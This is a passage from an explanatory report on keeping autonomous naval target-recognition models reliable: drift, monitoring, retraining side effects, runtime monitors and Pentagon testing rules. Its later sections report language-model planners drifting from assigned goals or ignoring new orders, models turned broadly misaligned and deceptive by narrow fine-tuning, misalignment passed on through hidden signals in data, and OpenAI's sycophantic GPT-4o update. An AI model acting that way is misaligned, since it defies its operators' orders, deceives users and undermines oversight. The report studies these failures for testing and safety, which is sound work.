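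Headquarters can also compare boats when they report. If one boat's sonar detects far fewer ships than the sonar on nearby boats, the most likely cause is a fault on that boat. If detections fall on every boat at once, the water or the traffic may have changed. But boats that left port together may foul at the same time, so the comparison works better if the fleet includes some recently cleaned boats.

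## Tracking how a model goes out of date

A boat with a working engine and a clean sonar can still get worse at recognising targets as conditions become less like those in its model's training data. Checking the boat's files won't reveal this, so engineers have to look for changes in its surroundings.

### How the surroundings change

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) describes three kinds of drift. Covariate shift means the inputs change but the right answers don't. For example, a mine looks different on sonar when it lies on rocks instead of sand, but it is still a mine. Label shift means the mix of objects changes, as when the fishing season opens and warships become a smaller share of the traffic. Concept drift means the same input now has a different right answer. If an enemy begins to lay mines from ordinary fishing boats, an image that used to show a civilian may now show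 a minelayer. These changes often happen together, such as when a fleet moves from the open ocean to a busy coast.

Label shift is easy to underestimate because the model's accuracy on each kind of object doesn't change. Suppose a model detects 95 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else. The table shows its results on 10,000 objects.

| | One object in ten is a target | One object in a thousand is a target |
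|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 1,000 | 10 |
| Targets detected | 950 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99.9 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 91% | under 9% |

A test in port would measure the same detection and false-alarm rates in both cases. But where targets are rare, an armed boat that fired at every alarm would attack the wrong object more than nine times in ten. To make 91 per cent of alarms real again, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent. They could achieve part of that cut by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm, but the model would then miss more targets.

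### Why recognition fails near the coast

The best public evidence of drift at sea comes from mine hunting. An underwater vehicle scans the sea bed with side-scan sonar, which sends pulses of sound to each side and builds a picture from the echoes. A model then picks out objects that might be mines. A mine typically appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow behind it. *BenthicDINO* (2026), a study of sonar models, reports that rocks and sand ripples also produce bright echoes and hard shadows.

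The US Navy described the problem in a 2023 SBIR request for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*. Its existing recognition programs suited sea beds that were even and had little marine life, but in coastal waters they could not tell targets from the clutter that marine life creates. When a company asked whether the sensors would change, the Navy replied that they probably would, but that it did not expect a program to work on datasets missing from its training. That condition is reasonable for a research contract, but no one can ensure that a boat on a long voyage will encounter only data like its training data.

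Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024) describe further causes in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, a paper largely from SeeByte, which makes mine-hunting software. Currents scour the sand around an object and marine growth covers it, which alters its appearance. Navigation errors and the way sound travels through the water can change its apparent size. Shadows lengthen with distance from the vehicle and hide more of the sea bed.

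New equipment can have a similar effect. The survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) lists differences in sonar brand and operating frequency among the reasons that real data doesn't match training data. Replacing a broken sonar with another make could therefore cause drift within hours.

Broader training may help a model cope with new conditions. The *BenthicDINO* model learned general features of sonar images from natural sea bed, with no shipwrecks and few if any man-made objects. On images of shipwrecks in a freshwater lake, taken with a different sonar, it outperformed models trained on labelled images from that lake. This is good evidence that a model can cope with a new place and a new sensor at once. It is weaker evidence about finding mines, which are much smaller than shipwrecks and may be disguised.

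### Project AMMO

In 2022 the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, began Project AMMO to keep mine-hunting models up to date. Verdict (2024) reports that DIU chose five companies, which together built a system for tracking, modifying and redeploying the models. Crews previously had to take a vehicle out of the water to install a new model. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that they can now send it remotely when the vehicle surfaces.

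Officially, a model update takes a few days instead of six months. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* puts the reduction at 97 per cent, which would leave about five and a half days, and says the Navy demonstrated the faster update at an exercise in autumn 2023. Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major who led the project at DIU, gave Bloomberg a similar figure, less than a week.

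DIU's Alex Campbell also told Bloomberg that the project had helped halve the time needed to search the sea floor for mines. Missions had become two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors. Much of this gain probably comes from having a model rather than sailors go through the footage, so these figures don't measure the benefit of faster retraining.

In *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, Domino Data Lab, one of the suppliers, claims that retraining time fell from twelve months to six days, a figure that does not appear in the officials' published statements. Its claim that deployment time fell from six months to six days agrees with the official figure. The company has an interest in the project's reputation. In April 2025 it won a $16.5 million award to continue the work and extend it beyond mine hunting, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal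 amid Pentagon software push*.

These accounts show that the Navy can replace a model quickly, but none gives detection or false-alarm rates before and after retraining, so it is unclear how much better the replacement is. Engineers also need labelled examples from the new waters before they can retrain a model. Haase, whose team works on naval target recognition, said in GovCIO's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’* that learning from one example or none would be ideal, but "that is not the world we live in at the moment".

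A fleet that is rarely in contact also gains less from faster retraining than the speedup suggests. Suppose a boat makes contact every 30 days, and during one contact it sends home pictures of an unfamiliar sea bed. If retraining takes 180 days, the boat receives the new model on day 180. If retraining takes six days, the boat still can't receive the model until its next contact on day 30. Making retraining 30 times faster therefore shortens the boat's wait by a factor of only six.

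### How much accuracy models lose

To decide how long a model can go without an update, a navy needs to know how quickly the model's performance declines. Public studies of this mostly use civilian data, which researchers can label years later.

Holzinger and Colletti used 37,921 portraits of American high-school students from 1905 to 2013. They trained models on all the portraits up to a cut-off year to classify students as male or female, then tested them on portraits from later years. They repeated this for many cut-offs and put the results in a grid, with a row for each cut-off and a column for each test period.

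The most accurate models were convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local details. They scored about 93 per cent on portraits from the period they had trained through, but averaged 79 per cent on later ones. The simplest network lost only 7 points, from about 69 per cent to 62. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the details which best separate the classes in one period are often the first to become misleading, as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. The convolutional networks were still much more accurate than the simplest network on later portraits, so a buyer should compare models by their accuracy at the end of the planned voyage rather than by how little they decline.

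The loss also depends on the task. Most models that sorted scientific abstracts by subject lost only about 3 points on a similar scale. The portrait figures average over gaps of many years, so dividing them by months would not give a meaningful monthly rate of loss for a boat.

Fraud detection may be a closer comparison to war, because criminals change their methods to avoid detection. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud-detection models over four successive periods. It measured their performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score of a model that was never retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions scored 6 to 10 per cent higher than this model, but their scores also fell.

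The score fell most steeply when the share of frauds dropped slightly, from 3.49 to 3.13 per cent of cases. That shift alone could have lowered a score of 0.27 only to about 0.25, so the model probably also became worse at telling fraud from honest business. The scores were poor from the start, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to how much a good target recogniser would decline. But the result is evidence against assuming that regular retraining restores a model's original accuracy.

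A navy could use Holzinger and Colletti's grid to measure how fast its sonar model goes out of date. It would keep every old version of the model, run each one on every new batch of labelled recordings, and see how accuracy changes with the version's age. The recordings would need to cover different coasts and seasons, or the navy couldn't separate the effects of time from those of place.

### What a boat can check by itself

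A boat at sea gets no confirmation of which of its alarms were right, so it can't calculate its own accuracy and has to rely on indirect signs.

One option is to flag inputs that don't resemble the training data. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) tested many such detectors on plankton images. Methods that had done very well on general image benchmarks were less dependable when the images had complex backgrounds, varied a lot within a species or showed unknown species. A cluttered sea bed poses similar difficulties. In more encouraging work described in the sonar survey, one technique detected unknown objects in sonar images better than two established methods. Engineers should therefore test detectors on sonar images before choosing one.

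A model can handle an unusual input correctly. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that statistical tests for changed inputs can raise an alarm when the model's performance has not dropped. If a boat gave up its permission to attack every time it encountered a new patch of sand, it would be of little use, and its commander would be tempted to turn the check off.

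The result also depends on what the boat compares its inputs with. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which deals with loan decisions, typically compares each year with the three before it. A boat that compared each week with the previous one could miss a slow change, such as barnacles growing on its sonar, so it should also compare new images with a fixed set from the training data.

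Confidence scores are easier to monitor, since most recognition models already produce one with each answer. If the average score falls, something has probably changed. But a model can give a high score to an object it was not trained on if the object shares enough features with a familiar one. For example, it might label a new kind of fish trap as a mine, with high confidence, because the trap has the same size and shape.

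Engineers can also compare several versions of a model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different sets of answers. Before deployment, they establish a normal range of disagreement by recording how far the most divergent set differs from the model's main answers on batches of data from familiar conditions. After deployment, the monitor repeats this calculation on each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is above, say, 95 per cent of the recorded values.

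The method needs no labels and no training data on board, and it takes little enough extra computing to run on a small vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on medical records, tissue images and ordinary photographs. They report few false alarms when a change in the data was harmless, and detection rates competitive with those of other methods when the change did damage. Their proof that the method works holds only under certain assumptions about how the data changes. Even if nothing changes, a 95 per cent threshold produces a false alarm in one check out of twenty. If each boat in a fleet of forty ran one check a day, the fleet would average two false alarms daily. The method can also miss a mistake that every version of the model makes, which is a real danger when all the versions learned from the same data.

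Separate sensors are less likely to make the same mistake. If a boat's radar indicates a large steel hull and its camera model reports a small wooden fishing boat, at least one is wrong, and the boat can hold fire without knowing which. There seems to be little published evidence on how well comparing sensors reveals drift at sea, and the comparison fails if one decoy fools both. Disagreement may also come from a misaligned camera, so the boat should report the raw sensor data as well as its conclusion.

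Guerneve and colleagues have the vehicle test its own recognition model during a mission. Their software inserts simulated objects into the sonar images that the vehicle has just recorded, adjusts them to look realistic, and runs the model on the result. Because the objects' positions are known, the software can count how many the model finds. It repeats this with objects in different places to map where detection is poor. The process takes half a second to a minute per sonar image, and the vehicle can return to the poorly covered areas at the end of its mission.

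Inserting simulated mine echoes into the sonar data measures lost detections directly, which the other checks can't do. But most of the published demonstrations were simulations, and the company has an interest in the result. A complete assessment requires the vehicle to cross an area in two directions, because the difficulty of detection depends on the viewing angle. The test covers only the shapes that engineers thought to insert, so it could fail to show that the vehicle misses mines of a new design. If fouling on the sonar weakens real echoes, the simulated ones may be too clear by comparison and inflate the score.

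Counting alarms may be enough to track label shift. In the earlier example, the model raises 104 alarms per 1,000 objects when one object in ten is a target, but only about 11 when one in a thousand is. False alarms alone would produce about 10, so a boat that counts 11 can infer that nearly all of them are false. It could then stop treating an alarm as enough reason to attack. But this works only while the false-alarm rate stays at 1 per cent. If the boat moves over rocks and the rate rises to 10 per cent, it will count about as many alarms as it did when targets were common, even if targets are still rare.

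An autonomous boat cannot detect a perfect disguise by checking its own data. If a minelayer looks and sounds exactly like a fishing vessel to the boat's sensors, the model's inputs and scores stay normal and no alarm goes off. Someone has to find out what the minelayer was doing and tell the fleet when contact resumes.

### Learning on board

A boat could also retrain its own model at sea instead of waiting for an update. If it moved from a sandy seabed to a rocky one, it could start adapting the same day, without sending large sonar files over a weak link.

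The main difficulty is getting correct answers for the model to learn from, because an isolated boat has no operator to supply them. In its 2023 request, the Navy asked for programs that learn in the field from the decisions of the operators who review their results. De Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system*, tested a related approach in 160 simulated environments, with different sea beds and eight levels of sensor noise. Their method also needs regular input from an operator, as Guerneve and colleagues acknowledge in the later paper.

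If the boat retrains its model on the model's own answers, the model may learn its own mistakes. Suppose the boat treats every alarm as a confirmed target and trains on it. In waters where one object in a thousand is a target, about 100 of every 109 objects added as targets will be rocks, fishing gear and other harmless objects. The retrained model will then raise more alarms on similar objects, and the boat will add those to its training data too. Keeping only the answers with the highest confidence scores would help if false alarms scored lower, but drift can lead the model to give its mistakes high scores.

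The boat may also lose what it learned earlier. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers, called weights. Training on images of rocks adjusts the weights to suit rocks, and nothing in the process preserves the settings that worked on sand. After a month over rocks, the boat might perform worse when it returns to its original waters. The Navy wanted learning "without affecting prior performance", but the request described what it hoped to buy, not a test result.

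Engineers can limit forgetting by storing older examples on board and mixing them into the new training data. They can also give the boat a fixed set of labelled images and have it reject any new version that does worse on them. This test would catch a loss of old skills, but not errors the model learns about the new sea bed, because the boat has no labelled images of it. If forty boats learn separately, the navy will have forty different models, none of which its testers have examined.

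The December 2025 GGE on LAWS negotiating text would restrict this kind of learning. It asked states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A boat could probably still learn to filter out its own engine noise, but gradually broadening what it classifies as an enemy warship would arguably break the rule, because that would change what it may attack. Another paragraph called for a legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies and selects targets, but lawyers can't review a change that a boat makes while it is out of contact.

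A safer arrangement would let the boat collect images that its checks flag as unusual and send them home for labelling at the next contact. Until then it could make itself more cautious, for instance by requiring stronger evidence before an attack, but it could not lower that requirement again without a person's approval. The boat would miss more targets in unfamiliar waters, but it could not teach itself to attack new kinds of object.

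### Planners built on language models

Designers might one day use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to plan a boat's route and tasks. The planner would choose each action using a growing record of messages and past actions. It could also fail through goal drift, in which its behaviour moves away from its original instructions as the record grows, even if nothing outside has changed.

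Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested four models in a simulated trading firm. They told each model to pursue one goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of its investments, and then sent it news and emails that favoured another, such as profit. They scored drift from 0 (no more than in an undisturbed run) to 1. Models given a simple instruction to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after thirty rounds. A more forceful instruction to follow only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

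Drift was harder to prevent in another experiment, where the models had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares, even after 64 rounds, although in the hardest version it kept a few that it should have sold. The models generally drifted more by failing to sell shares than by buying the wrong ones.

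Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, and drift fell sharply in most cases. This suggests that the record's content matters more than its length, and that the models tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier actions. The evidence for that explanation is only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

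Newer models did much better under direct pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test and found almost no drift over thirty rounds in any model except GPT-4o mini. But several of the models that had resisted the pressure did drift when they continued from the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across the experiments.

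If an update replaces a boat's planner but keeps the old planner's log, the new planner might inherit the old one's habits. Clearing the log would avoid that, but would also delete useful information, such as which ships the boat has already identified. A compromise might be to keep a short list of checked facts and discard the record of past decisions.

Menon and colleagues also changed the main instruction halfway through a run, as headquarters might when a boat regains contact. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one, while the Claude version that reasons before answering usually switched. A navy should therefore test whether a planner obeys a new order after a long period under the old one, rather than infer this from how well it resists distraction.

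The experiments don't show how often a weapon would depart from its orders, because the models had no sensors or weapons and only traded imaginary shares in short simulations, with two opposed goals and unusually persistent pressure. Developers have since released newer models, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their tests to compare future ones. Engineers would need to run the actual planner through simulated voyages of realistic length, with changing orders and false messages. They should also enforce the expiry time and the permitted area in separate software, so that these limits still hold if the planner departs from its orders.

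## Checking what an update changes before it is sent

Retraining a model to correct one mistake usually also changes its answers in unrelated cases. A boat that installs the new model at sea may use it for a month before anyone on shore learns how well it works, so engineers need to find as many of these changes as they can before they send it.

### Why fixing one mistake changes other answers

In ordinary software, a programmer can often correct one rule without changing the others. A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so training that adjusts them for one kind of ship also adjusts them for every other kind.

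Suppose a model keeps mistaking a new enemy frigate for a merchant ship, and engineers retrain it on 500 pictures of the frigate. The training gives more weight to features that distinguish the frigate from merchant ships, such as a helicopter deck at the stern. Some hospital ships also have helicopter decks, so the retrained model may rate them as more likely to be warships than before.

The rest of the boat's software may also depend on how the old model scores its targets. Suppose the boat may attack only when the model's confidence score is at least 0.9, a threshold that testers chose because 98 per cent of the old model's alarms above it were real. If the new model generally gives higher scores, a fishing boat that used to score 0.85 might now score 0.92, which is high enough to permit an attack. This can happen even if the new model is better at telling ships apart. Engineers therefore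 have to set the threshold again for each new model. They also have to remeasure the baselines for any drift checks, such as the expected rate of false alarms, because the existing ones came from the old model.

### Counting negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure how much an update breaks with the negative flip rate (NFR):

NFR = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases tested

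Suppose engineers run the old and new models on the same 10,000 pictures. The new model corrects 300 of the old model's errors and makes 200 new ones.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent, and the NFR is 2 per cent. The improvement is almost certainly real, because if the two models were equally accurate, 500 changed answers would very rarely split as unevenly as 300 corrections to 200 new errors. But half of the new model's errors are on pictures that the old model got right, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which pictures these are. If ten of them are hospital ships, they lower the accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

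Retraining can cause flips even when nothing else changes. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3 per cent of the test photographs correctly, but their results differed on 10.4 per cent of them. Assuming an even split, replacing one copy with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2 per cent of the photographs, with no gain in accuracy. Even when they replaced an early network, AlexNet, with a far more accurate one, the negative flip rate was 3 per cent.

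According to *ELODI* (2022), flips typically include mistakes that the new model makes with high confidence, so a stricter confidence threshold would not stop them all. An update can also make a model easier to fool. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which the old model withstood deliberate manipulation of an image and the new one did not. An enemy using decoys and paint might find this weakness even though a test on ordinary images would miss it.

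Engineers can reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with a larger penalty on examples the old model got right. In one test this cut the NFR from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Giving those examples more weight without comparing outputs helped slightly on one set of photographs but worsened the results on another. Averaging the answers of many networks cut the NFR further, to 1.70 per cent, but needed about sixteen times as many weights, which may not fit on a small boat's computer.

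The method also assumes that the old model's correct answers are still correct. If an enemy has begun to lay mines from fishing boats, the old model's "civilian" label for those boats may be out of date, and training that preserves it would keep the mistake. Engineers would have to correct the labels before deciding which of the old answers to protect.

### Operators who learned the old model's mistakes

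People who review a boat's reports gradually learn which ones to doubt. An operator might know, for example, that the model identifies warships well but often mistakes large trawlers for them in rough seas. A new model with different weaknesses makes that knowledge misleading.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with online workers in a game. An AI assistant recommended whether to label each of 150 objects defective. The worker could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer for no gain or loss. The assistant was right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares.

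Halfway through the experiment, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85 per cent. The teams earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of mistake, but otherwise they earned less than teams whose assistant had not improved, because the workers had to learn the new pattern of mistakes.

Performance settled again before the game ended, so the harm from the update may be temporary. But a naval operator who reviews ten alarms a week would need almost two months to see as many cases as the players saw after the update. If the boats make contact on different dates, the operator will also receive reports from both versions for weeks and will need to know which version each boat is running. Engineers could send operators a short list of what changed, with pictures of typical new mistakes. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a US Department of Defense guidebook, lists "calibrated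 trust" among the areas where testing is critical. Operators have calibrated trust when they rely on a system only as far as its performance justifies.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining avoids new errors. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, then measured the share of the first model's correct answers that the second also got right. In the invented example above, that share is 9,300 out of 9,500, or 98 per cent. For one model that predicted deaths in hospital, it was 40 per cent, although the second version was more accurate overall. A navy's models should keep more of their correct answers, because the first version in this test had so little training data, but the result shows that average accuracy can rise even when an update introduces many new errors.

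### What narrow training did to language models

The most surprising side effects have appeared in language models. Engineers often adapt these models by fine-tuning, which means training them further on a small set of examples.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts the experiment that began this line of research. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about killing people or taking over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6 per cent of the time on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

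Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance, and every set made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make quick money, the model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank in its suggestions. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

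Wang and colleagues also mixed bad examples with good ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 75 per cent of the code or 25 per cent of the health advice was bad. With as little as 5 per cent bad data, the model still scored zero on the misalignment test, but a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to villainous characters had already grown stronger. Engineers might therefore get an earlier warning by examining a model's internal activity as well as its answers. But the researchers already knew what behaviour they were looking for, and an unexpected fault would be harder to find.

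The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve openly available models on secure code and on insecure code, and compared the results on 240 prompts. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill.

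Wang and colleagues reduced a model's misalignment to almost nothing with only 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that quick repairs in its own experiments depended largely on the length of the training answers. Once the researchers corrected for length, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three repair methods made the bad behaviour rarer, but certain prompts, including harmless ones, could still trigger it. A tester who used only the standard questions might wrongly conclude that the fault had gone.

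A single score can also hide what changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured several behaviours separately and found that deception increased most consistently after fine-tuning. Answers also became less coherent in every model, and some models became less capable. The researchers trained each combination of model and data only once, so the exact pattern may not repeat.

Checking the training data by eye may not be enough either, if another model produced it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write number sequences and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

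### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable, and it encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

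OpenAI's automated tests of the update gave good results, and so did a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results. It began restoring the earlier version on April 28, and the restoration took about a day.

A navy could repeat this mistake if it tested a new recognition model, a new map and a new lost-link program separately and then sent all three together. Testers need to try the exact combination that the boats will run. They should also be able to delay a release because something seems wrong, even if no test has failed. OpenAI could watch its users continuously and saw the problem within days, but a navy whose fleet reports once a month would probably take weeks to notice a similar one.

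### How far this applies to target recognition

A target recogniser chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it can't give malicious advice. It is also usually far smaller than the two open models that became misaligned consistently. The language-model experiments are therefore poor evidence about how often retraining would damage a sonar or camera model. The image experiments by Yan and colleagues are a closer comparison, although their photographs of everyday objects are much clearer than sonar images of a cluttered sea bed.

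The need to test behaviour that nobody meant to change probably does carry over. If engineers retrain a sonar model on one new type of mine, they should also test it on rocks, wrecks and submarines. The language-model results apply more directly to a planner built on a language model. Fine-tuning the planner to write better search routes might change how it responds to a recall order, so testers should check that response too.

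### Making the model fit the boat's computer

Engineers may have to compress a model before a small boat can run it. They can store each weight with fewer bits, remove weights that seem to matter little, or train a smaller network to imitate the large one. Reducing each weight from 32 bits to 8 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, so it also takes less time to send over a slow link.

Rounding shifts the scores slightly. Suppose a boat treats anything scoring above 0.5 as a possible target. A fishing boat that scored 0.497 before compression might score 0.503 afterwards and become a false alarm. Most objects score well away from the threshold and keep their labels, so average accuracy may hardly change. The errors will tend to fall on objects that were already hard to classify.

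In its manual for operational testing of AI (Manual 5000.101), the Department of Defense (2024) tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different platforms. In practice, they should repeat the flip count on the compressed model, comparing it with both the model now on the boats and the full-sized new one. If the fleet has two kinds of computer, each needs its own test.

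### Testing before release

The easiest check is a regression test, which runs the old and new models on the same stored cases. Engineers can count the cases the two models classify differently, and set a separate limit for each kind of object. They might accept a few changes from one type of warship to another but none from hospital ship to target. A computer can finish the test overnight, so engineers can run it after every change to the model.

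A regression test can only find mistakes on the kinds of cases in the store. By the zero-failure bound, showing that a model mislabels fewer than one hospital ship in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The world has few hospital ships, and 3,000 pictures of the same dozen are much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

The test also becomes less reliable if developers use it repeatedly. If they train twenty versions and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. Manual 5000.101 deals with this by requiring an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set has to include unfamiliar examples and grow over time. The manual also warns that training twice on the same data can produce different models, so testers have to examine the actual file that will be sent.

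Engineers can then run the new model in a simulated boat for thousands of voyages to see how a changed answer affects the rest of each voyage. For instance, a model that detects ships slightly later might leave the boat too little time to identify them before they pass. Engineers can also safely test dangerous combinations, such as a jammed link and a crowded harbour. Burak Oktenli's Modern War Institute article proposes that permission to attack should lapse when the model changes. He wants testers to check whether outdated evidence can still be used after a version change. In a simulator, they could install the update just before the boat fires and see whether the old permission still works.

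A simulator includes only what its designers thought to put in. If the same program also generated the model's training images, the model may do well in simulated tests by recognising quirks of the simulator that don't exist at sea. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, says digital models such as simulators must be combined with live data so that testers can check and correct them.

Tests on the real hardware reveal problems with timing, memory and heat. Suppose a sonar produces an image every 0.2 seconds, but the new model takes 0.4 seconds to process one when the boat's computer is hot. Unless the software skips images, it falls behind, and after a minute it is processing an image that is half a minute old. A test on a fast computer ashore wouldn't show this. However, hardware tests are slow, so they cover few situations, and testers tend to use equipment in good condition.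 A model that works with a clean sonar on the bench may do badly with one that has barnacles on it after two months at sea.

The last check is to run the new model on boats at sea in what is called shadow mode. Both models receive the same images, but the boat acts only on the old model's answers, and the new model's answers are just logged. Suppose a boat sees 200 objects a day and the models give different answers on 5 per cent of them, as in the 10,000-picture example. After thirty days, the boat has 300 disputed images to send home, and people on shore can label those instead of all 6,000.

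Shadow mode can't reveal mistakes that both models make. At the rate in the example, there would be about 120 such mistakes in the 6,000 images. It also can't show where the new model would have taken the boat, because the old one chose the route. The boat needs enough computing power to run both models. If it reports every thirty days, the decision is delayed by at least that long. A navy could save time by using test vessels near the coast, if the waters there are similar enough to those where the fleet operates.

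After a boat switches to the new model, it could keep running the old one for a while and attack only if both identify a target. This would block every mistaken attack that comes from a negative flip, since the old model was right in those cases. But it would also block attacks on targets that only the new model recognises, such as the frigate that prompted the update.

### A monitor that the update cannot change

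Some errors will get through all of these tests. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks each action just before the boat takes it and blocks any that breaks a fixed rule. The DoD (2025) lists runtime assurance, the general name for this approach, among the methods in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems.

The monitor might allow the weapon to fire only if all of these are true:

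- The boat's authority has not expired.
- The boat and the target are both inside the permitted area.
- The boat has not used up its permitted number of attacks.
- The radar measures the target as at least 80 metres long.
- The permission to attack was issued for the model version now running.

These rules are simple enough that engineers can test them thoroughly and sometimes prove mathematically that the program follows them. No such proof exists for the recognition model, which has millions of weights. If the monitor runs on its own processor, from memory that a model update can't write to, and controls the firing circuit, engineers can replace the model without verifying the monitor again, though they still have to test that the two work together.

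A monitor's main weakness is that it can enforce only what its sensors can measure. A 150-metre hospital ship inside the permitted area and time would pass every rule on the list. The monitor would prevent attacks on small fishing boats, but also on small warships. If it relies on the same satellite navigation as the rest of the boat, false signals could give both the wrong position. The monitor also can't make up for a model that misses real targets, because it only blocks actions.

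The rules can also go out of date. If commanders declare a new protected zone, somebody has to add it to the monitor, which is impossible if the monitor accepts no changes. Designers could let it accept new restrictions by radio but require a technician in port to remove one. An enemy who forged a message could then stop the boat from attacking, but could not give it wider permission to attack.

### What American rules require after a change

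After a weapon's first operational tests, the Department of Defense requires further testing of any change to check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools where feasible, and these tools suit regression tests and simulation. The department also requires a legal review when it modifies an autonomous weapon, to check that the weapon still complies with the law of war. In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the requirement for senior officials' approval.

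The directive doesn't say how much the algorithms must change before the change counts as substantial and needs a new senior review, so it isn't clear how these rules apply to a model that is updated every month. Twelve updates could each seem minor but together change the weapon substantially. Testers could guard against this by comparing each new model with the version that officials approved, as well as with the previous one.

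The rule on legal review sets no minimum size for a change, so read plainly, it might cover every retrained model. The threshold of significant impact in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS is more practical, but somebody has to measure the impact before deciding whether lawyers need to see the change. A table of flips for each kind of object would give testers and lawyers something definite to judge.

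Manual 5000.101 requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue while the system is in service. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it fits a target recogniser well. It does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon plans to add when test methods mature. A planner built on a language model would therefore fall outside the manual, though the directive would still apply to the weapon.

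The newest rules, in an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, treat code written with AI's help as unverified, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Program offices must confirm that an AI system performs well enough before they deploy it, and must monitor it continuously in operation. When a boat is out of contact, this monitoring is as hard to do as the monitoring that the presidential order requires.

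MeriTalk adds that AI-written automated tests need the same kind of review as human-written code. This matters because an AI program that gets a requirement wrong may write faulty code and then a test that the code passes. The instruction also requires a record of the models and important datasets used to produce or test the software, which would help engineers trace a fault that appears months later.

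### The case for speed and the case for delay

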